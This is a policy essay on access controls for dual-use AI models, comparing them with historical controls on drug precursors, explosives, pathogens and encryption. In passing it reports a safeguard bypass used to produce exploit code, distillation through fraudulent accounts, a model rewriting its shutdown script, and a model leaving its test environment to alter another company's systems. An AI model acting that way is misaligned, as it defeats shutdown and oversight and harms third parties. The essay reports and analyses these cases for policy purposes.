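On June 12, 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, effective immediately. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it shut off both models for everyone, including the hundreds of millions of people to whom it had released Fable 5. Its other models remained available.

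The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the firm warns that checking who logs in may not be enough, because a foreign employee might use a model indirectly, through a company's sales software or programming tools, without opening an account with the provider.

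The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had used it to find several software flaws and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and reported that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the bypass added little to what attackers could already do, though Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. Anthropic also said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions anonymous reports that officials feared a group linked to China would use the bypass to reach Mythos.

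*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time, but it flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

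Nationality is a crude signal of malice even when a provider can observe it. Suppose that 600,000 of the million users in the running example are foreign, and that eight of the ten malicious users are among them. Foreigners are then more than twice as likely as Americans to be malicious, but barring them still costs honest users about $120 million a year and prevents only $40 million of harm. If the provider cannot tell who is foreign and bars everyone, the cost rises to $200 million and the harm prevented to $50 million. When *h* is $5 million, excluding a group prevents more harm than it costs honest users only if more than about 40 in every million of its members are malicious.

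Officials worried about foreign spies rather than fraud might reasonably expect nationality to be more informative. But a spy agency can recruit a citizen or take over a citizen's account, and an American criminal could have used the same bypass. Identity checks designed for another purpose would not have been enough to carry out the order, since Anthropic's accept driver's licenses, which do not generally prove nationality.

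### Privacy and unequal access

Identity checks can connect people's names to the questions they ask. Wybitul warns that this creates risks of surveillance and leaks. An outside company, Persona, holds the photographs of users' faces and documents for Anthropic. Anthropic promises in *Identity verification on Claude* not to train models on this data or share it for marketing, but it can consult the records, for example to review an appeal, and may have to disclose them in response to a valid legal demand. An honest researcher who studies her own government's spying software might prefer a weaker model to putting her name on file, because the risk to her outweighs the benefit of access.

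The checks can also favor people in richer countries. The price of a paid plan or a security key is a larger share of a low income, and OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic rejects digital identity cards and temporary paper documents, which excludes people who have no other ID. Professional certificates that are common in one country may not exist in another. Wybitul suggests that providers manually approve such people until they can recognize local credentials.

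Some applicants have trouble verifying their identity even in countries that OpenAI supports. *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* describes about ten attempts by Alenezi, a security researcher in Saudi Arabia, using his identity card and passport. A user in South Korea reported more than 100 failed attempts to photograph a national identity card, after which the system blocked further attempts before examining any document. Neither country is poor, and the complaints do not establish why the checks failed, but applicants whose documents are harder to verify could fare worse.

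Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can hide this unfairness. If a programmer in a poor country can pay only $40 for access and a richer colleague would pay $200, wrongly rejecting her counts as a fifth of the loss of wrongly rejecting her colleague, even if she would use the model just as well.

### Why screening does not reach downloaded weights

A developer could ask for identification before letting anyone download a model's weights, but one approved person can give a copy to everybody else. The developer also loses the threat of exclusion, because it can't cut off a user who already has a copy.

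Hosting companies can still screen their own customers, which may stop opportunists who lack the hardware to run a large model, unless they find a host that doesn't screen. Screening a hosted model's customers therefore works best until people can download an equally capable model, which may take only six or seven months, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in hacking ability. After that, screening prevents much less harm, but honest customers who want the hosted model still have to prove who they are.

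## What have controls on other dual-use goods achieved?

Governments had to decide who could have dual-use goods long before language models existed. These goods have both honest and harmful uses. Pseudoephedrine, for example, is a decongestant that criminals also use to make methamphetamine, and pharmacists, like AI providers, cannot see a customer's intent. Governments have tried purchase limits, identity checks, licenses and bans. Researchers have measured the results fairly well for methamphetamine, but they have much less evidence on explosives, pathogens and encryption.

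### Methamphetamine ingredients

Most recipes for methamphetamine need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which take a complex industrial process to make. In 1988 the US Congress regulated bulk powders of both but not tablets, so producers bought tablets. Congress restricted ephedrine tablets in 1993 and large sales of other medicines containing either chemical in 1996, but exempted blister packs, and producers turned to those.

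The largest effect came from closing suppliers. In May 1995 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that had probably supplied more than half of the ingredients used to make methamphetamine nationally. People with colds could still buy medicine off the shelf. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and admissions for treatment fell by 35%. But the price returned to its original level within four months, and purity and admissions were close to earlier levels within 18 months. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially. Shostack, in *It's hard to change a market*, quotes Dobkin and Nicosia's conclusion that the operation worked because so few companies supplied the ingredients, and that it might be hard to repeat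 with cocaine or heroin.

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much cold medicine each customer could buy and made stores move it behind the counter. Most also made customers show identification, and 24 made stores keep a logbook of buyers. Congress then applied similar rules nationwide.

According to Safety News Alert's *Would prescription-only pseudoephedrine cut down on meth use?*, the number of "lab incidents", which include seizures of laboratories, chemicals and dump sites, fell by 71%, from 24,155 in 2004 to 6,951 in 2007. The laws caused only part of that fall. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) used differences in when states acted to separate the laws' effect from the national trend, and estimated that the laws cut the number of laboratories by 36%. The true fall may have been larger, because some police departments used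 the logbooks to find laboratories. For example, if the number of laboratories halves but police become 10% more likely to find each one, the number they find falls by only 45%.

Yet people apparently used as much methamphetamine as before. Its price did not rise, and the share of workers and hospital patients who tested positive did not fall. Dobkin and colleagues infer that users switched to methamphetamine from elsewhere, probably including Mexico. The DEA had estimated that the smaller US laboratories supplied only 35% of the methamphetamine that Americans used in 2004. The laws still did some good, because home laboratories leave toxic waste and sometimes catch fire.

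Even that gain shrank after 2007, according to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), a report by Congress's auditors. Lab incidents rose again when producers adopted a new small-scale method and began "smurfing", which means recruiting groups of people who each buy the legal amount at several stores. Some states linked their stores' logbooks electronically. This stopped people from exceeding the limit under their own name but did not reduce lab incidents, because producers could recruit more buyers. Incidents did fall in Oregon and Mississippi, which required a prescription, although two states are too few to rule out other causes.

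Methamphetamine supplied from elsewhere has meanwhile become purer. A witness before the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) cited DEA tests in which seized methamphetamine averaged 96.6% purity in 2022.

The retail limits also harmed honest customers in a way that legislators may not have expected. Drug companies wanted to keep their products on open shelves, so they replaced pseudoephedrine with another decongestant, phenylephrine. Perrone (2024), in *FDA says decongestant in many cold medicines doesn't work. So what does?*, reports that US regulators have since concluded that phenylephrine does not relieve congestion when swallowed. Americans were spending about $1.8 billion a year on medicines that contained it.

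A prescription requirement would have burdened customers more. Pink Sheet's *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach* (2013) cites a study, backed by the medicine makers' trade association, which estimated that a national requirement would reduce use by 83%. The association had an interest in a high figure. But if honest users' gains in the running example are spread evenly from zero to $400, an equally burdensome check that drove away the 83% who gain least from the model would deprive them of about $138 million a year, nearly three times the harm that all ten malicious users do.

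### Explosives ingredients

The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148 bars members of the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations. One is hydrogen peroxide, which people use in weaker forms as a disinfectant. Professionals can still buy the stronger products, but sellers must verify their status. Each country can ban sales to the public entirely or license individuals. According to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025), at least 16 of the 27 member states have a ban and eight issue licenses, some for only a few chemicals. Sellers in all member states must report suspicious purchases.

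The burden on an honest hobbyist depends on where she lives. In Sweden she can apply for a license for four of the chemicals, but in France she has to use a weaker product or do without.

There is little evidence of benefit. The European Commission lists attacks with homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester and London in 2017, and Lyon in 2019. An earlier, looser version of the rules applied in those years. It did not stop every attacker, but nobody knows how many others gave up or aroused a shopkeeper's suspicion. The current regulation required an evaluation by February 2026. The Commission held a public consultation in 2025 but does not appear to have published the result.

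Even a careful evaluation would have trouble detecting a large effect. Suppose Europe averages one such attack a year and a new rule halves the rate. The expected number over five years falls from 5 to 2.5. But there is a one-in-eight chance of two or fewer attacks in five years even if the rule does nothing. Dobkin and colleagues could measure the effect of the cold-medicine laws because police found thousands of laboratories a year.

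### Dangerous pathogens and made-to-order DNA

The US select-agent rules cover several dozen pathogens and toxins, including the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. At first they governed only transfers between laboratories. After anthrax spores mailed to journalists and senators killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to anyone who possesses these materials. A laboratory now has to register with the government, secure its samples and keep an inventory, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access.

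In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues published a study of how these rules affected research on anthrax and Ebola. The number of papers and authors grew after 2002, but each paper took two to five times as much US research money as before. The rules may not explain all of that increase, because the government also put much more money into the field, and the extra money may have gone to less productive projects. More scientists also entered and left the field from year to year, which did not happen in research on a comparison bacterium that the rules did not cover.

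We cannot tell from the record whether the rules prevented attacks. No comparable attack has followed the 2001 letters, but such attacks were also very rare before them. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, sent the letters. He died before any trial, and a scientific panel later judged that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had legitimate access and a long professional record, the kind of evidence that AI providers now accept from security researchers.

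The select-agent rules govern physical samples, but the genomes of many pathogens are public. Companies that make DNA to order can turn that nonrival information into a physical good, so they are a natural place for a check. A company that screens orders compares each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and verifies the customer's identity. This should be a small burden for most honest customers, because few of them order anything that resembles a listed pathogen.

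US screening has nonetheless remained largely voluntary. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government issued guidance in 2010 as a voluntary best practice and later made screening a condition of federal research funding. Under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), funded researchers could buy only from companies that screened. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the office that it was unclear whether a new version existed. Legis1 (2026) reports that, as of July, Congress's own researchers could not find out either.

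The 2024 version covered only federally funded work. A group of DNA companies follows a common screening protocol, but a customer who fails a member's check can try a company outside the group. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill from January 2026 that would make screening mandatory for US suppliers. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for the same requirement in June.

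With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the voluntary screening system by ordering fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them shipped the fragments. The test showed that the screening had large gaps, but it did not show that a mandatory system would have the same ones.

### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The software is dual-use because it protects both a shopper's card number and a spy's instructions. It is the closest precedent for model weights because both are nonrival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else.

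In the early 1990s the US government classed most encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a license from the State Department. From 1992 companies could get quick approval if they limited keys to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about a trillion, which is few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all. Each additional bit doubles the number, so nobody can try every 128-bit key.

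Honest users abroad therefore got weaker protection. Netscape, whose web browser was then the most popular, offered a version with 128-bit encryption to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French programmer, broke a message encrypted by the weaker version in eight days, using idle time on about 120 computers. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could force them to use those keys.

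There is little public evidence about how much crime or espionage US export controls on encryption prevented. The US National Research Council judged in 1996 that the controls had helped to delay the spread of strong encryption, but it still recommended relaxing them. The delay was partial at best. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Foreign programmers could also write their own software, and a 1999 survey from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the US.

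US export rules on encryption produced some odd distinctions. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer named Phil Karn export a book that contained printed encryption code but refused to let him export a disk with the same code, even though a foreign reader could type the code in from the book.

In January 2000 the US government allowed companies to export most commercial encryption of any strength after a technical review, and let people put source code online if they notified officials. By then it was under pressure because American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors and online shops needed stronger security. Members of Congress were also proposing legislation to loosen the rules, and the government faced lawsuits it might lose.

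### Are model weights speech?

The best-known lawsuit came from Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. According to Lawfare, a website about law and national security, the State Department had refused to let him share an encryption program he had written or the paper that described it. A district court held that both were speech under the First Amendment. Requiring permission to publish them was therefore a prior restraint, a form of censorship that American courts rarely allow.

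An appeals court agreed with Bernstein in 1999 but then withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place. In 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should consider what the code does as well as what it expresses. The Supreme Court never settled the question.

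Model weights are harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's program. A programmer can read source code and learn a method from it, while nobody can read billions of weights that way. But researchers publish weights partly so that others can study them, and people use them to produce text. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases part of its argument on the right to receive information, which a model's users would have even if the model had no rights. A second Lawfare article notes that people also train AI models on protein folding, and an argument based on text would be weaker for those models than for ones that write essays.

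Even if courts treat model weights as speech, a government might be able to restrict them because of what people can do with them. A rule against weights that help people make pathogens would be easier to defend on that ground than a rule against weights that generate unwelcome opinions.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court described such protections in 1965, when it ruled on a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The board had to decide quickly, and if it wanted to ban a film, it had to go to court itself and prove its case. The court then had to rule promptly. A regulator that applied these rules to model weights could not keep a developer waiting indefinitely while it looked for better evidence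 of danger.

The June 2026 export order made the issue more urgent. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that month that the most important legal questions in AI all concern the First Amendment. Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* reports that Ball wants lawyers to go beyond the slogan that code is speech and find cases that would show why creating, distributing and using advanced AI are forms of expression.

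### Which lessons carry over to AI models

Whether a control can work depends on how people get the good and what they can do with it afterward.

| Good | Physical? | Traceable? | Used up? | How easily can a malicious user replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoephedrine | Yes | Partly, through store logbooks | Yes | Drug users can buy imported methamphetamine |
| Explosives ingredients | Yes | Partly, through licenses and sellers' reports | Yes | Depends on the chemical |
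| Pathogen samples | Yes | Partly, through inventories | No, laboratories can grow more | Depends on the pathogen |
| Made-to-order DNA | Yes | Yes, through orders | Not entirely, laboratories can copy it | Some suppliers don't screen |
| Encryption software | No | Hardly | No | Very easily, from abroad or free online |
| Hosted AI model | No, but it runs on the provider's machines | Yes, through records of requests | Each answer takes a new request | Often within months, from an open-weight model |
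| Downloaded weights | No | Hardly | No | Depends on what else is available |

A hosted model resembles pseudoephedrine more than encryption software, because users have to come back for every answer, as a methamphetamine producer has to come back for more tablets, and the provider can refuse the next request. The history of smurfing suggests that a limit per person is weak when recruiting another person is cheap. Unlike a pharmacist, though, an AI provider can look for a common plan in the requests from many accounts. The select-agent rules suggest that vetting the users of hosted models would also have limits, since a vetted insider can still be dangerous and the checks can make honest research more expensive.

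The 1990s encryption controls suggest that licensing downloadable weights can at most delay the spread of a capability. Withholding weights might delay attackers for longer than the encryption controls did, unless foreign developers publish an equivalent model, because training an advanced AI model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while Phil Zimmermann could write a strong encryption program largely by himself. The case for delay could also be much stronger for a model that helps people attack others, since encryption mainly protects the person who uses it.

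The cold-medicine laws are another reason to doubt national limits on release. They closed many local drug laboratories without reducing drug use, but the closures still reduced the pollution that laboratories cause. If a country stopped its own developers from publishing weights and its criminals downloaded foreign ones, it would get no similar benefit, because the harm comes from using a model, not publishing it.

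The DEA succeeded in 1995 because drug producers use up their ingredients, so closing two suppliers left them short. The same approach would not work on AI models, because copied weights never run out and closing a malicious user's account does not make answers scarcer for anyone else. The nearest equivalents to those ingredients are physical goods in other parts of the supply chain, such as AI chips or made-to-order DNA.

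Fixed lists are a weak point in controls on both hosted models and weights. The European Commission's *Commission cracks down on chemical supply behind illegal drugs production* describes how drug gangs avoid listed ingredients by using "designer precursors", substances that have hardly any legitimate use and that existing controls do not cover. In November 2026, two committees of the European Parliament backed rules that would ban them and make online marketplaces check sellers' authorizations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). Restricting AI models above a fixed test score would similarly encourage developers to stop just below it, and attackers could then retrain the weights to perform better.

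Regulators could also stagger new controls on AI models so that their effects can be measured. States happened to pass cold-medicine laws at different times, which let economists compare states that had limits with those that did not yet. A provider could introduce a new check on hosted use for one randomly chosen group of customers before the others, then count how many honest people gave up and how much suspected misuse moved elsewhere. This experiment is not possible with published weights, because they become available in every country on the same day.

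## Which release rules have been proposed for hazardous models?

Most people in the debate over open-weight models want something between banning all of them and publishing everything. Their proposals differ most over what a developer should do when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, which is often the case before release.

### Release by default

In August 2025 OpenAI published its gpt-oss weights two days before it launched GPT-5, a stronger closed model. Meta, long a supporter of open weights, had delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future ones closed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues against holding open models back in this way. It proposes that governments permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome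 measure can reduce.

The commentary treats confidence in an estimate as a third component of risk, alongside probability and severity, so an alarming but uncertain estimate counts for less than a firm one. Weitzman took nearly the opposite view when he asked analysts to justify leaving out unlikely, extreme outcomes. An expected harm already accounts for uncertainty, so discounting it again for low confidence means treating an unknown risk as smaller than the best estimate of it.

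The case for doing so is that restriction has drawbacks too. If only closed companies offer the best models, everyone else has to rent them and cannot inspect or adapt them. By the time of the commentary, developers had shared 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. Rules on licensing and liability are also harder for open developers to comply with, because they cannot monitor how people use their models.

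This rule depends on open models adding little harm, and on banks, security companies and others catching most of that harm. In 2025 the commentary could reasonably call the advantage to bad actors "negligible", but by April 2026 an AI agent was solving RAND's hacking challenges without skilled help. The rule does allow restrictions when good evidence supports them, and the commentary would accept compulsory outside evaluation before release, with a written justification of the decision, so the commentary's position is closer to that of the supporters of testing than its title suggests.

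Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, makes an economic-liberal case for open weights that relies more on restrictions failing than on misuse being rare. He was answering Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, who had argued that open weights discourage investment in better models and would lead to the state providing AI. Stout replies that a public good doesn't need a state to provide it. Linux is free, and companies have built Android and much of the cloud-computing business on it. If customers leave a paid model for a free one, he thinks the paid one was not worth the extra money.

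That reply is weaker if the free model is partly a copy of the paid one, because the paid model's developer can then lose its customers even if its research was worth far more than it cost. In July 2026 the White House said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, that is, by training it on Fable's answers. Stout regards this as a security failure at the hosted service. The provider can see new accounts, payments and patterns of requests long before a regulator can. Anthropic had earlier disclosed that three Chinese laboratories took more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

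Stout wants providers to police their own services. This might slow the spread of new abilities to open models, but it does nothing about weights that people have already downloaded. He relies on defenders also having open models to deal with those, since few people can afford a $200-a-month subscription to protect every device they own.

### Tests before release

In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei accepted the textbook argument for open-weight models without dangerous capabilities and called them "a public good". He would require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested for whether it could help with hacking or biological weapons and for signs that the model itself might misbehave. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

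He did not want to ban American companies from using Chinese open models. The people who would use a model for an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban would protect Anthropic from competition without making anyone much safer.

Mandatory testing works only if the tests detect danger before release and somebody acts on the result. The statement specifies neither a pass mark nor who would run the tests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports another objection. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which large companies benefit from safety rules that make it harder for competitors to release models.

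The US government has adopted a much narrower version. An executive order from June 2026 lets companies give security agencies early access to models that are good at hacking, but the agencies cannot approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In August officials showed companies a more detailed framework. It covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, probably those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Ramkumar, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, 2026). Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky even though it is voluntary.

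Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. A month later, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for it to be published, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview.

The exemption makes some sense if open models always trail closed ones, because reviewers then see a dangerous ability in a closed model several months before anyone can download an open model that has it. But the warning helps only if somebody uses those months to prepare. The exemption also lets a company avoid the review by publishing the weights.

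Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University writes in Tech Policy Press that during a hacking test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should exempt Muse Spark 1.2 from the same tests.

Some people object that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, for example by retraining them through the provider's service. Testing the model with its safeguards removed would address the objection more directly.

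### Tiers and safety margins

*Beyond the Binary*, published in February 2026, proposes releasing models in tiers, in which a model's openness depends on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer from those who want a restriction, who bear it when release is the default.

DeepSeek adopted a rule of this kind on December 3, 2026, in a 12-page summary of its risk policy. It still intends to publish weights, but it now approves hosting and publication separately. It compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones in four areas: hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It assigns the model a separate tier in each area, so a model that is mediocre overall can still be placed in the top tier for chemical and biological weapons.

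| Tier | Standing in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis of how close the model is to a red line, safeguards that preferably still work after release, and a committee's approval |
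| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | The committee's approval, and an analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red line |

DeepSeek will test every model intended for download with the filters that protect its hosted version turned off. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that when the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model, the model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down 12% of the time with filters and 40% of the time without them.

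The threshold for each tier rises as competitors release stronger models. Suppose DeepSeek has an L2 model in May and Moonshot publishes a stronger one in June. DeepSeek's model then drops to L1 and needs no special approval, although it is as capable as before. This is another instance of the problem of many small additions, which DeepSeek has partly anticipated. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek's risk estimates record a release's cumulative contribution to the danger as well as its marginal one. But the tiers depend only on the comparison with other models.

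The L3 margin is a stronger protection, because a red line need not move when a competitor publishes something. If nobody can recall the weights, the margin has to cover later improvements by attackers as well as errors in the tests. Suppose the red line is a 10% chance that an amateur could make a certain pathogen with the model's help. Testers estimate the chance at 4% and are confident that it is below 7%. If better tools double the chance within a year, it could reach 14%, which is above the red line.

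ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numbers and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the margin, so outsiders may be unable to check it. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee has at least seven members, all from DeepSeek's departments, and can invite outside experts. The company keeps its evaluators separate from the staff who manage releases. 刘 doubts whether such promises will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

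### Withholding models that could help make pathogens

The 2025 forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* considers models that would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. It estimates that publishing such models would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if they existed only in hosted form, behind good safeguards.

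Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people according to the post. The author puts the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. Exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the estimate of 100,000 implies a chance closer to 0.3%, or deadlier pandemics. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the loss is between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. The author doubts that publishing the weights instead of hosting the model would bring ordinary benefits that large.

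Yet the author thinks that publishing the weights would probably do more good than harm at this level of ability. Outside researchers could study and retrain the weights to learn how to keep AI under control, and the public would better understand what AI can do. The author estimates a roughly 30% chance that AI systems take over from humans, and expects this and other AI dangers to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Reducing that toll by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives. Nobody could measure an effect this small or even be sure of its direction, since open weights might also help outsiders build more powerful AI.

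The author would therefore not campaign for or against such releases, but favors withholding more capable models that can make AI research about 1.5 times as fast or can copy themselves and keep running without human help. The author also expects models to become much more dangerous once they can speed up the design of new biological weapons.

One commenter replied that safety researchers had hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and worked mostly with much smaller ones. If so, developers could release only small models, which become dangerous later than large ones, and still preserve most of the benefit to research. Another commenter pointed out that terrorists already have simpler ways to do enormous damage and rarely use them. The author agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but thought that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify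 such low probabilities.

### Controls on DNA, hosts and chips

Once weights are public, a government can still control the other things an attacker needs. The forum post suggests that strict screening of DNA orders, with serious identity checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from amateurs. Its author also guesses that removing virology from a model's training data might cut the risk to a half or a third. If these two effects multiply, expected deaths fall from 100,000 a year to fewer than 25,000. The author expects screening to be less effective against people who use AI to design new pathogens.

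MacCarthy proposes regulating the companies that host models. The US government would ban any open-weight model that failed its tests, and the ban would apply to Hugging Face and the cloud companies that rent out servers to run such models. He accepts that determined criminals might still find copies, as they find guns and pirated films, but thinks the ban would keep the model from most people.

Stout opposes bans on open models, but his reading of the law also points to hosts as the target for any restrictions. Adding a foreign developer to the US government's Entity List restricts exports to that company but does not stop Americans from downloading its models. The law on emergency economic powers exempts informational materials, which may include a free model file. He thinks restrictions on services and transactions have the best chance of surviving in court.

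A third group of controls applies to chips. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and large-scale distillation. His main aim is to keep China's government from gaining a military advantage. These controls would reduce misuse only indirectly, by slowing the training of models outside the reach of US law.

Stout considers chip controls an expensive way to gain time, because Chinese companies are replacing American suppliers and can make up for weaker chips with plentiful electricity. He cites a study of export controls that the United States placed on China in 2007. Imports of the controlled goods fell at first, but the affected Chinese companies then spent more on research and filed more patents. The extra time could still be valuable if governments used it to build defenses such as DNA screening.

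### How China's government treats open release

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so any rule about them depends partly on the Chinese government. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for security and controllability in that speech, and that Chinese regulations give development and security equal weight. He concludes that the government has not decided how to balance them.

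The Chinese government could stop a company from publishing weights, so Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Officials also have reasons to favor open release, which spreads Chinese technology into products around the world, wins goodwill and undercuts expensive American services. A chip shortage makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve all their users, and people who download the weights use their own chips.

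Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead the Chinese government to ban publishing models, because it already watches the country's internet closely. He thinks a major cyberattack using a Chinese model might, as might a demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen. Even then, officials might let publication continue but order developers to remove dangerous training data. They may also expect American companies, whose models are about six months ahead, to run into any serious trouble first.

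Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, likewise judge that government support has mattered a great deal to Chinese open-weight models but may not last. Companies can also change their release policies on their own. Alibaba kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed, which Webster attributes to the company's interest in selling cloud services, then resumed publishing weights with Qwen 3.8.

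### How the rules compare

| Rule | What somebody has to measure | Who decides | If a foreign developer publishes anyway | Cost of wrongly allowing release | Cost of wrongly preventing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release by default | Proven harm, and the benefits a restriction would destroy | The developer, unless a government makes its case | Nothing changes | Misuse continues while the evidence accumulates | Rarely arises |
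| Mandatory tests | Dangerous abilities, with safeguards removed | A government or an outside tester | Preventing a domestic release achieves much less | A dangerous model passes and stays public | Users lose a safe model |
| DeepSeek's tiers | Rank among other models, and distance from a red line | A company committee | More models fall into the lower tiers | Same as for tests | Users depend on the hosted version |
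| Withholding at high capability | Expected deaths, and the effect on later dangers | Ideally an impartial third party | Deaths occur anyway | Many more deaths | Less outside safety research |
| Controls elsewhere | How many attackers need DNA suppliers, hosts or chips | Governments and suppliers | DNA screening still works, but foreign hosts escape a ban | Attackers find another supplier | Delays and costs for honest customers |

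A foreign release matters most for mandatory tests. If tests stop an American release that would cost society $500 million a year, and Moonshot publishes an equivalent model five months later, the tests save only five months of losses, or about $210 million. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because biological weapons threaten it too. MacCarthy suggests making tests a condition of selling any model in the United States. He argues that the US government gives up a bargaining tool by exempting open models.

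To compare the two kinds of error, let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *G* the gain from publishing a safe one and *L* the loss from publishing a dangerous one. Publishing is better than having no model at all if

*p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

In the earlier example where publishing gained $150 million a year or lost $500 million, the limit is 23%. Supporters of release by default and of safety margins could accept that limit and still disagree about publication. If the evidence allows any value of *p* from 5% to 40%, nobody can show whether *p* is above or below 23%. Release by default then permits publication, because opponents must show that *p* is above the limit. A rule that requires a safety margin forbids it, because the developer must show that *p* is below the limit.

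The limit is much lower if the developer can host the model. Suppose hosting would keep $120 million of the $150 million and prevent the misuse. Publishing the weights would then add $30 million if the model is safe, and would be worthwhile only if *p* were below about 5%.
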